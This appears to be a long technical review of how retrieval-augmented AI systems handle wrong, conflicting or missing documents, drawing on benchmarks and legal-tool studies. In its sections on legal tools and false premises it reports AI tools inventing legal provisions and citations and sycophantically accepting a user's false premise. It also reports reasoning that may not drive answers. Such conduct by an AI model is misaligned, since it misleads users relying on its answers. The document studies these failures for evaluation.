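Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use the knuckle example to show why a final answer doesn't reveal which source determined it. They build on ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark that measured how the "tug-of-war" between sources changes with the quality of the evidence. Newer experiments vary how much of the retrieved text is false.

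In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked two models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o got 74 right and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Both models then answered again with three passages. The true passages came from a Wikipedia search, and Llama wrote the false ones. This table shows the share of each model's originally right answers that it no longer got right.

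| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers with no false passages, and only 14 more when all three were false. This is weak evidence that retrieval itself caused most of the losses, because Yigit-Sert counted any answer that failed to state the correct fact as wrong, and does not report checking that the Wikipedia passages contained it.

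Many of those 28 answers were probably too vague rather than false. Yigit-Sert also rated how assertively the models worded their wrong answers, from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with none. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with no false passages must have averaged less than 0.4, so at least 60% of them were hedged. Replacing a right answer with a hedged one makes the response worse but doesn't introduce a false statement.

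The errors with false passages were more serious. One model correctly answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but when given two or three false passages, it answered 97 billion without any sign of doubt.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 2,250 questions from three public datasets. They had a language model alter the retrieved text, for example by swapping a name or adding a contradiction. Gemini's accuracy fell from 84.9% with the original text to 63.0% with the altered text. That was still better than the 44.7% it scored without documents, because many of the altered passages left other useful information intact. Partly false documents can therefore raise overall accuracy while turning some right answers wrong.

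In a deliberately extreme test, they gave Gemini 500 TruthfulQA questions, each with the most common misconception as the only document, and it got 15.0% right. They did not run those questions without documents, so it is unknown how many of the errors the misconceptions introduced. GPT-4o answered 74 out of 100 questions correctly on the same dataset, which suggests that a capable model would have known many of the answers.

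### Making the model check for conflicts

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a five-step prompt. It instructs the model to give the answer the document implies, give its own answer, compare the two, find the claim behind any conflict and judge whether it contradicts established facts, and then give a final answer. This raised accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0% on the misconception test and from 63.0% to 78.1% on the altered text. A simpler instruction to override the text if it conflicts with established facts achieved most of the gain on the altered text, reaching 73.5%.

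But the five-step prompt lowered accuracy on the original text from 84.9% to 67.2%. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if the text is false for more than 54% of questions:

17.7 points lost on true text / (17.7 lost on true text + 15.1 gained on false text) = 54%

Few collections are that unreliable. The researchers also tried using the five steps only when a separate check found a strong conflict, but this was one percentage point better than using them on the same number of questions chosen at random. The method is therefore a poor default, though it may help with sources that a developer already distrusts.

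A model's written explanation of a conflict may not determine its answer either. The researchers tested this by inserting a false statement into the models' reasoning, which said that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the document completely. Gemini's accuracy on altered text fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so its answers depended heavily on its reasoning. The same insertion barely changed the accuracy of three Claude models, so their reasoning may mostly have accompanied answers they would have given anyway.

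*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models received documents over several turns of a conversation. The researchers tested four model families with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models readily acknowledged contradictory evidence, but this did not reliably change their final recommendations. The researchers found internal signals that represented the danger and evidence that the models attended to them, yet the models still failed to act on them. Changing the prompt did not fix the problem. Single-turn tests overestimated the models' robustness by a factor of three to four, so chatbot developers should test whole conversations.

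### Right documents that the model does not use

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model ignores good evidence. They split 4,500 medical and general questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets. Three models answered each facet from the retrieved text alone, from memory alone, and from both.

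The researchers label evidence "overridden" when the search finds text that appears relevant, but the model fails to answer from that text alone and succeeds when it can use its memory. This label applied to 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the general ones, while the search found no relevant evidence for only 7.0% and 5.8%. They conclude that models fail to use evidence far more often than the search fails to find it.

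The label does not support such a strong conclusion, because relevant text does not always contain enough information to answer the question. One of the paper's examples asks which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game. The best passage had a high similarity score of 0.82, but none of the passages supported the right answer, Billy Vessels. The model declined to answer when told to use only the text, and answered correctly when it could use its memory. This counts as overridden evidence, even though the model used its memory to supply an answer that the text did not support. The 28.4% and 42.3% figures therefore overstate how often models ignore good evidence.

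In another of the paper's examples, retrieval clearly introduced an error. When asked about the national descent of a particular Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory but answered "Bosnian" when given retrieved text. When told to use only that text, it declined to answer, so the strict instruction would have prevented the error but not restored the correct answer.

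Strict instructions also lowered the average scores. On the hardest general questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.473 using only the text, 0.515 using only memory and 0.579 using both. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer and give no credit for declining when the text is insufficient, so they favour the modes that allow memory.

*IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Elchafei and colleagues. When the search found all the necessary documents, every model tested did well, and the paper calls leading models "highly reliable readers". When the search missed some, models that knew the answer tended to rely on their own knowledge. The paper recommends improving search before trying to improve the model.

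The results disagree partly because Elchafei and colleagues used smaller, older models. The type of bad search result also matters. *IRB* counts a search as failed when it misses a necessary document, and a capable model can fill that gap from memory. A document that states a specific false answer is harder for a model to disregard. In the earlier test of outdated guidance, even GPT-5.5 abandoned 89% of its correct medical answers after reading one superseded statement. A system that does well in a test with missing documents can therefore still fail when a document is wrong.

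### Blended and invented provisions

Some answers cite text that does not exist. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as making certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court cannot accept a late filing. The rule contains no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved. The model appears to have attributed one court's statement to the rule itself, which has much more authority. The statement is probably also wrong, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional.

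A false statement can also combine accurate pieces. In the *Winter Rose* opinion, the Tenth Circuit discusses a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court found one application of one subsection of the supervised release statute unconstitutional, and explains why that ruling did not help the defendant. Westlaw's answer applied the word "unconstitutional" to the whole section and attributed the ruling to the Tenth Circuit. Every piece of that claim appears in the opinion, so it would probably pass a check for matching words.

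Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with two doctrines that have similar names. It described the equity clean-up doctrine as closing the courts to a person who has acted unfairly or in bad faith. That is the definition of the "clean hands" doctrine. It matches the case the tool cited, which discusses only clean hands.

Blending also affects questions about several people or companies. Leung and colleagues asked their system for the sentences of two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz, whose cases were in different courts. It correctly gave Ward four years, but for Ruiz it gave only a right to appeal within 30 days, when his sentence was five years in prison. In another answer, it added two figures from the text and reported that a company had cut its debts by $50 million instead of $30 million. The researchers suggest splitting such questions into separate ones and using code for arithmetic. Splitting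 the question would keep the defendants' facts apart, but it takes an extra search and model call for each person.

A model can also invent a fact when the retrieved passages lack the information. When asked how much a company raised in December 2018, Leung and colleagues' system answered that it had raised nothing. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court's decision in *Reid v. Fargo* does not mention an earlier case called *The Hesper*, although the Court expressly relied on it. A model that receives only parts of an opinion has no basis for claims about the rest. It would be safer to instruct the model to limit such statements to the passages provided, or to have the software search the full document for the name.

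### Citations added after the text

If a system adds citations after writing its answer, as Magesh and colleagues suspect Westlaw's tool does, it may cite a document that supports a sentence but had no effect on its wording.

This does little harm when the statement is true and the source supports it. The risk comes from matching finished sentences to sources by similarity, which measures whether two texts share a subject, not whether they agree. The best match in a legal database for the false sentence about *Robers* would probably be *Robers* itself, because no other opinion discusses that exact question in those words. The second pass would then add an accurate link from the false sentence to the case that refutes it.

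A retrieval-augmented system can cite sources for nearly all of its wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluated 3,000 answers each from the commercial system CustomGPT.ai and a Gemini-based system. Excluding questions that were designed to be unanswerable from the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and the Gemini-based system gave 70. CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and the Gemini-based system reported retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers. In most of these cases, the search had returned text that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

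These figures measure how often a wrong answer came with a source, not how often a cited source failed to support its claim. Measuring the second would require comparing each claim with its source. CustomGPT.ai also attached citations to 11% of its refusals, so a citation is not a reliable sign that the system found the answer.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, probably make the problem worse. They have more claims to support and more sources to mix up, and they may write a sentence long after reading the document behind it. Recording which passage each note came from would help, because the agent could then reuse those links in the final report instead of searching for new ones.

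A developer can test whether a claim came from its cited passage by removing the passage and running the question again. If the claim disappears, the passage probably produced it. If the claim remains, it may have come from the model's training or another passage. This test takes at least one extra model call per citation, so it is more practical for evaluating a sample than for checking every answer.

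Asking the model to cite each source as it writes avoids the separate matching step, but the model can still cite the right passage and misstate it.

### Contrastive decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring every possible next token. Contrastive decoding computes the scores more than once with different documents in the prompt, then uses the differences to adjust the choice. An earlier version, context-aware decoding, compares the scores with and without documents:

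adjusted score = score with documents + α · (score with documents − score without documents)

A larger α favours tokens that the documents made more likely. This can help when a model relies too much on its training, but Chen and colleagues point out that following the text more closely is the wrong behaviour if the text is false.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the documents with each other instead. Their method first has the model estimate whether each document is sufficient context for the question. At each token, it adds that estimate to a measure of how clearly the document points to particular next tokens. It then uses the documents with the highest and lowest totals:

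adjusted score = score with all documents + ε · (score with the highest document − score with the lowest document)

Here ε is the gap between the two documents' totals, capped at 1. In an invented example, a company cut its food waste by 8%, but with all the documents in the prompt, the model scores "5" at 2.0 and "8" at 1.8. With only the highest-ranked document, "8" scores 3.0 and "5" scores 1.0. With only the lowest-ranked one, "8" scores 1.0 and "5" scores 1.5. If ε is 0.4, the score for "8" rises to 1.8 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.6 and the score for "5" falls to 2.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.8, so the model writes "8".

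To test the method, the researchers wrote documents about 568 invented company facts that no model could have learned in training. Each question came with one correct document and others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Documents | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 5 | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
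| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 5 | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 | 10.6% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 10 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

Context-aware decoding made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the models had no relevant memory to subtract. The new method did better in every comparison, but even at its best it got about four out of five questions wrong. Because a false document can still count as sufficient context, the method is probably better at demoting irrelevant documents than false ones. On ordinary question sets, where the documents rarely conflict, the gains were often below one percentage point.

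The method also requires a separate calculation for every document at every token. Because it requires access to the model's scores, it doesn't work with many commercial models, which developers can use only through a service that returns finished text. Developers using those models need remedies that work on the prompt or the final answer.

### Shorter prompts, quotations and visible conflicts

Going from five to ten documents made every method in the table less accurate. With ordinary decoding, the 2B model lost about a third of its correct answers. The extra documents were all false, outdated or irrelevant, so this test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of conflict, and it doesn't show that a shorter prompt is the remedy. On Li and colleagues' ordinary question sets, the same increase in documents mostly raised accuracy slightly. Leung and colleagues reduced their errors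 partly by passing more passages to the model, although fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

A developer should therefore remove documents that conflict or no longer apply before reducing the maximum number of passages. A strict limit helps if most of the extra passages are distracting, but it can exclude the only passage that contains the answer. The best number depends on the collection, and testing five, ten and twenty passages on the same questions would take little work.

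Another remedy is to have the model quote the relevant passage before it answers. Software could then catch some inventions easily, for example by searching Rule 4007 for the quoted paragraph and finding that it isn't there. Quoting would help less with *Chizmar*, where the model could accurately quote the trial court's ruling from the Alaska Supreme Court's opinion, so the prompt should also ask who made the statement and whether the court accepted it. Quotations make the answer longer and slower to produce, and the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation.

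When two sources disagree and the system can't reliably choose between them, it can show both to the user. Models already do part of this fairly well, since those in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* readily acknowledged conflicts. Showing both also preserves useful corrections that would be lost under Setiawan's check, which declines to answer whenever the closed-book answer conflicts with the answer given with documents. In the knuckle example, the system could report that the retrieved page links cracking to arthritis but that this contradicts what the model learned in training, and offer to search for medical evidence.

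When sources conflict, putting the disagreement first, with the date and source of each position, makes it harder to miss. If a response begins with a firm recommendation and mentions the conflict three paragraphs later, a hurried reader may act on the recommendation. Users will learn to ignore warnings if the system reports every small difference, so it should report only conflicts that would change the answer.

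## Handling false premises and questions of plain fact

A false-premise question is based on something untrue, such as a ruling that a court never made. A retrieval system searches using the user's mistaken wording. Unless the developer has set a minimum similarity score, an embedding search returns something even when the collection contains nothing relevant. The best match may share a name and a subject with the question without supporting its premise, and the model can then treat this match as confirmation.

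### An invented judge

The Stanford test of legal research tools included two questions about the career of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for the judge's notable opinions, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision by a federal district court in Virginia. The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. It was also hardly notable, since it was unpublished and had only one citation outside the case's own history.

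The researchers think the search matched the wrong Luther. The plaintiff was William Luther, and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words, so its vector probably lay close to that of "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten". The model then attributed the opinion to the judge named in the question, although its own answer described an appeal against a decision by a Judge Ellis.

GPT-4 answered both Wilgarten questions correctly without retrieving documents, while Lexis+ AI got both wrong. If GPT-4 is a fair substitute for the model inside Lexis+ AI, retrieval introduced both errors. Westlaw's tool also got both right, so a system that retrieves documents can avoid these errors.

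One way to avoid it is to look names up exactly. A search for "Wilgarten" in a list of federal judges would find nothing, and the system could report that. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares embedding search with plain text matching on five questions that the document could not answer. The embedding system answered four of them anyway, while the text-matching system answered none. It also didn't decline any of the answerable questions. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the result makes sense because a text search can return nothing.

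Background details in a question can also misdirect the search. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, each question followed a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains and jumping a fence. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that was about the scenario but did not contain the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenarios, all 10 models correctly declined to answer more often. A developer could search with only the final question, but in law the background often determines which rule applies, so this would sometimes remove necessary details.

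### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can also lead a model to accept a false premise. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI a trial question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's 2015 decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. The results exclude this question and the trial question about abortion law.

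Retrieval may do little to prevent such an error. The guides that Ask Practical Law AI searches, for instance, are unlikely to list how each justice voted, so the results can be on the right subject without containing the fact that would correct the user.

In the main test, Westlaw's tool made errors on false-premise questions, but the researchers attributed none of its hallucinations to sycophancy. A false premise can therefore lead to a wrong answer without sycophancy, for example when the model misreads a case that nearly fits.

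*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that models are less likely to correct a false claim when it comes inside a routine task, such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion." Legal requests often take this form. A lawyer may ask for a paragraph explaining why a case supports the client, and the tool may write it without checking whether the case does. Magesh and colleagues see a particular risk for people who represent themselves in court. These users may also be less able to spot the mistake.

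### When the search corrects the user

Retrieval helps when the results include a source that contradicts the user. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that government negligence can violate someone's right to due process. The tool replied that intentional interference can violate due process but negligence cannot, and cited cases for both points.

Another question was outdated because the law had changed. The question was whether a six-year deadline applied to employees who sue under the False Claims Act over retaliatory firings. It came from a Supreme Court case that had found the statute ambiguous, but Congress had since amended it to specify the deadline. Lexis+ AI explained this and cited the updated section. Retrieval had an advantage over training alone here, because a model may have learned mostly from text written before the amendment.

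These successes don't show that retrieval helps on average. GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI each hallucinated on two of the ten Stanford questions that reversed a real holding, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on three.

The scoring also favours cautious tools on false-premise questions. The researchers accepted a report of a failed search as correct only for these questions, so a tool that gave that reply to all of them would get a perfect score. The rule is still reasonable, since a lawyer looking for a case that doesn't exist needs to know that the search found none.

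The rule also makes exact wording matter a lot. "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal. If all 20 of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers had reported a failed search, its accuracy on this type of question would have been 95% instead of 5%. When a tool searches only a narrow collection, a failed search is weak evidence that a premise is false.

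### Obscure and well-known facts

On factual-recall questions, retrieval should help most with obscure facts, which a model is less likely to have learned. Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested this with PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and found that retrieval helps with less popular facts that models struggle to recall, according to Thakur and colleagues' summary.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests models separately on facts they know and facts beyond their training. Without search, every model got 98.5% to 99.5% of the known facts right. They got only 19% to 39% of the unknown facts right, largely because they often declined to answer. When GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched, they got 84% to 86% of the unknown facts right.

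With known facts, there is almost nothing to gain and a lot to lose. The net change in accuracy from retrieval is

change = (1 − a) · r − a · f

where a is closed-book accuracy, r is the share of the remaining questions that retrieval answers correctly, and f is the flip rate. Suppose r is 85% and f is 2%. If the model already knows 30% of the answers, retrieval adds about 59 percentage points. If it knows 99%, retrieval costs it about one point. The break-even point is r / (r + f), or about 98%.

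One remedy is to let the model decide when to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the unknown facts but only 1% of the known ones, which avoids most of the risk of flips. The Haiku and Mistral models in the same test often failed to search when they needed to. This approach is also risky for facts that have changed since training, because a model can be confident of an outdated answer.

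Searches for obscure facts can find the wrong subject. Examples include the wrong Luther and the Magma Cube passage that misled a model about the Sulfur Cube. A system can reduce such errors by checking a second detail, such as the court or year, before it accepts a match.

Other facts may be missing from the text that the system searches. A passage from the middle of an opinion may leave out the author or the court, and it may name a different judge whose earlier ruling it discusses. The database's metadata usually includes the author, but a tool can use that metadata only if the developer has connected it to the search. This table shows how many of the 10 Stanford questions about each kind of fact the systems answered accurately.

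| Fact requested | GPT-4, closed-book | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the opinion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Year of the decision | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal citation | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 got eight of the ten years right from memory, perhaps because some questions included a citation whose volume number narrows down the date. Westlaw's tool got none right, with nine incomplete answers and one wrong one. Its database almost certainly contains all ten dates, so the tool probably did not look them up.

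### The CRAG benchmark

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without retrieval on eight types of questions, 4,409 in all, about finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge. The models are now old, but the benchmark reports right, missing and wrong answers separately for each condition.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1,205 | A person's birth date |
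| Simple fact with a condition | 689 | A stock price on a certain date |
| Comparison | 536 | Whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier |
| False premise | 525 | The name of Taylor Swift's rap album (she has not released one) |
| Aggregation | 489 | How many Oscars Meryl Streep has won |
| Set | 403 | The continents in the southern hemisphere |
| Multi-hop | 382 | Who acted in Ang Lee's latest film |
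| Heavy processing | 180 | How many days Thurgood Marshall served on the Supreme Court |

The researchers also labelled each question by how quickly its answer changes. They labelled 437 questions as real-time, meaning the answer changes within seconds, and 564 as fast-changing, meaning it changes at most daily. The answers to the rest change more slowly or not at all.

The benchmark supplies up to 50 web pages for each question, which the researchers saved when they wrote the question so that the pages and the answer date from the same time. It also has searchable databases covering 2.6 million people, companies, films and other subjects, including decoys with similar names. The researchers estimate that the web pages contain the answer to 85% of the questions, but that the top five pages contain it for only about 69%.

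The prompt told each model to reply "invalid question" to any question with a false premise and "I don't know" when unsure. A right answer scores 1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1, so the average score equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This table shows the results for the two best models on 1,335 of the questions.

| Model | Material supplied | Right | Missing | Wrong | Score |
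|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 33.5% | 53.0% | 13.5% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 web pages | 35.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 web pages and databases | 41.3% | 33.6% | 25.1% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 web pages and databases | 43.6% | 26.3% | 30.1% | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 32.3% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 web pages | 35.6% | 33.3% | 31.1% | 4.5 |
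| Llama 3 70B | 5 web pages and databases | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50 web pages and databases | 40.6% | 27.8% | 31.6% | 9.1 |

With the most retrieved material, GPT-4 Turbo gave 10.1 percentage points more right answers and 16.6 points more wrong ones than it did without retrieval. Retrieval therefore introduced errors on at least 16.6% of the questions, or about 220, and on more if it also fixed some old errors. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results. Llama 3 70B's results changed much less, partly because it had declined fewer questions without retrieval.

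Retrieval was worthwhile for GPT-4 Turbo only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one (10.1 / 16.6). That may be true for a trivia app but is unlikely to be for a legal or medical service.

The results by popularity fit the pattern from PopQA. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo scored 21 on popular subjects, 11 on less popular ones and 8 on obscure ones. Retrieval raised its score by 7 points on the less popular subjects and 6 on the obscure ones, but lowered it by 4 on the popular ones.

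Plain retrieval scored much lower on real-time and fast-changing facts and on false premises. For a fast-changing fact, the retrieved page must contain the latest figure as well as cover the right subject. A direct connection to the source, such as a stock exchange's price feed, is better when one exists.

Yang and colleagues also tested five commercial products between May and July 2024, including Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT Plus. The products answered 53% to 63% of the questions perfectly and gave wrong answers to 16% to 25%. They handled false premises much better than plain retrieval did but still struggled with fast-changing facts.

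Part of the improvement on false premises may come from differences in grading. People graded the commercial products, while software graded the plain systems using published instructions that accepted only the exact reply "invalid question". Under those instructions, a plain system that explained in its own words that Taylor Swift had not released a rap album would have received no credit.

### Newer tests of false premises

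*IRB* offers a newer comparison of models with and without retrieval. About 200 of its 1,000 questions have no valid answer. Its software creates these by taking a fact from Wikipedia and changing a detail, such as a surname or a date. The table shows how often each model identified them as unanswerable.

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 35% |
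| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 22.8% |

Detection of false premises rose in four models and fell in the other four. The drops for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret because both models tend to say that any question has a false premise. The large gains for the two GPT-5 models suggest that a model with stronger reasoning can use the documents to notice a mismatch, though even GPT-5 missed about half of the false premises.

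The legal tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw did better on the Stanford questions, probably because many of their false premises were easier to recognise. One premise was that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight, and half a page of case law is enough to raise doubts about that. In *IRB*, the retrieved document can match everything in the question except a surname, and a model that overlooks the difference will answer the original question instead.

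Telling the model to look for false assumptions can help it catch them, but can also make it reject true ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieval, on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) likewise found that checking assumptions poorly makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

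Retrieved documents can reduce this opposite error. In the Minecraft test, models without documents denied the existence of the item or feature in 32.4% of their responses to the unanswerable questions. The share fell to 13.8% with one search and 17.5% with repeated searches. Even after a search, one model, Qwen3 32B, claimed that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 armor points. It actually gives 4, but the collection lacked that information.

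### Better search can make abstention worse

Improving the search does not necessarily help with unanswerable questions. When Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting and reranking to their system, correct abstention fell in all 12 models they tested. In a separate comparison of 11 models, increasing the number of passages from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. A stronger search may find passages that come closer to matching the question, which are harder for the model to reject. Developers should therefore repeat their tests on unanswerable questions after every change to the search, even if accuracy on ordinary questions has improved.

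A plain instruction to abstain can work fairly well. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt instructed models to reply "No answer" when the passages lacked enough evidence. With several passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 correctly judged whether a question was answerable 83% of the time. In the remaining cases, it either answered without enough evidence or declined unnecessarily.

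A useful test set pairs each false-premise question with a sound version, so that a model can't score well by challenging every question. It should also vary how the mistake appears. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) does this with 3,610 questions. Some assume something false, some state the user's mistaken belief openly, and some add an unrelated sentence. Test sets for legal tools should include drafting tasks as well as questions.

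The errors that retrieval repairs and introduces differ by question type, so each type needs its own test.

| Question type | What retrieval can repair | What it can add | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule or doctrine | Gaps in training and invented sources | Misread holdings and misgrounded citations | Compare every claim with its cited source |
| Jurisdiction-specific | Missing local rules | A rule from another court or state | Change only the place and check that the answer and citation change |
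| Time-specific | Knowledge that predates a change | A superseded rule that replaces a correct memory | Ask about dates before and after the change |
| Treatment of a case | Gaps about lesser-known decisions | An overruled rule taken from a later opinion | Mix overruled cases with valid ones |
| False premise | Mistakes that a contrary source exposes | A near match that seems to confirm the mistake | Pair each question with a sound version |
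| Unanswerable | Guesses, if the results show what is missing | An answer based on similar text | Ask about things documented after the collection's cut-off date |
| Obscure fact | Missing or vague memories | A fact about someone or something with a similar name | Include similar names and invented ones |
| Well-known fact | Very little | A wrong answer in place of a right one | Use questions the model answers correctly without documents |
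| Fast-changing fact | Outdated memories | An old figure from a saved page | Record the time of the question and of each source |

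## Checking an answer before relying on it

A person reading a finished answer can't see what the search missed or how the model used the passages it received, but can compare each claim with its source. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a way to do this in law. They argue that an evaluator should ask whether the cited law entitles the writer to make each claim, which they call having warrant, and that asking only whether the answer is accurate or its citations are real is not enough.

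### Five conditions for each claim

A claim has warrant if its authority exists, applies to the jurisdiction and the facts, is current on the date in question, has the status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. An answer that presents a dissent or a trial court's ruling as binding law, for example, gets the status wrong.

A claim needs this check only if it could change what the user does. For example, "you have 30 days" needs it, but "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" does not.

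In the earlier appeal deadline example, a user who lost a case to the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Pass | The rule is real |
| It is current | Pass | The rule is still in force |
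| It has the status claimed | Pass | It is a binding federal rule |
| It applies | Fail | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) governs when a federal agency is a party |
| It supports the claim | Fail | It sets the deadline for ordinary civil cases, not this one |

The correct 60-day period ends on June 30. A user who asks in early May would just file sooner than necessary, but one who asks on June 10 might give up an appeal that is still possible. A jurisdiction filter would not catch the mistake, because both rules are federal. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company, so the checker needs the facts of the question as well as the source.

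Checking claims one at a time can still miss an omission. "The ordinary deadline is 30 days" is true and well sourced, but it would mislead this user. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore also score whether the system responded suitably, which may mean answering, narrowing the answer, asking for a missing fact, warning the user, correcting a false premise or abstaining. Here, a suitable response would give both deadlines and explain that the department is a federal agency.

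### What the pilot found

The researchers tried the method on six questions. For each, they wrote three answers by hand: a confident statement of a default rule, a broad refusal, and a careful answer limited to what the law supports. This table counts the passes in their appendix.

| Type of answer | Number | No fake or off-topic source | Claims have warrant | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
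| Default rule | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad refusal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Careful answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A check for fake or off-topic citations would have passed all 18 answers, although only 7 were suitable. The refusals contained no unsupported claims, but they left out information the user needed.

The researchers wrote the answers to produce this pattern, so the counts don't estimate how often real systems fail. Two of the default answers cite no source and passed the citation check only because there was nothing to look up. The paper's main text incorrectly describes every default answer as citing a real source.

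The pilot is also weak evidence against ordinary accuracy scores, because the researchers did not calculate any. An answer key would have caught at least three of the five bad default answers, including the 30-day deadline. Accuracy scores are more likely to miss the error when a correct answer cites the wrong source, but none of the 18 answers was such a case. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a larger test on the output of real systems, and accept that their case would be weaker if checking warrant rarely changed the results.

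### Checks that software can do

Some of these conditions are easy to check automatically. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project, a US non-profit that runs the case database CourtListener. Its Citation Lookup takes the user from a single citation to the case. Developers can check a whole brief with a separate service, which compares its citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. A connector also lets several AI assistants search CourtListener directly.

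A citation flagged as missing from the database may still be real, so someone should look for it elsewhere before calling it fake. A citation that matches may belong to a different case from the one named in the answer, so software should compare the names too. Hicks notes that the lookup doesn't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for.

Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it on a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, Hicks recommends a commercial citator for finding overturned cases.

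Software can also search a source for quoted words if it allows for ellipses and bracketed changes. The table shows where software can help with each check and where a person still has to read.

| Check | What software can do | What a person must read for |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the citation and compare the case name | Whether an unmatched source exists elsewhere |
| Quotation | Search the source for the exact words | Who is speaking, and whether the court agreed |
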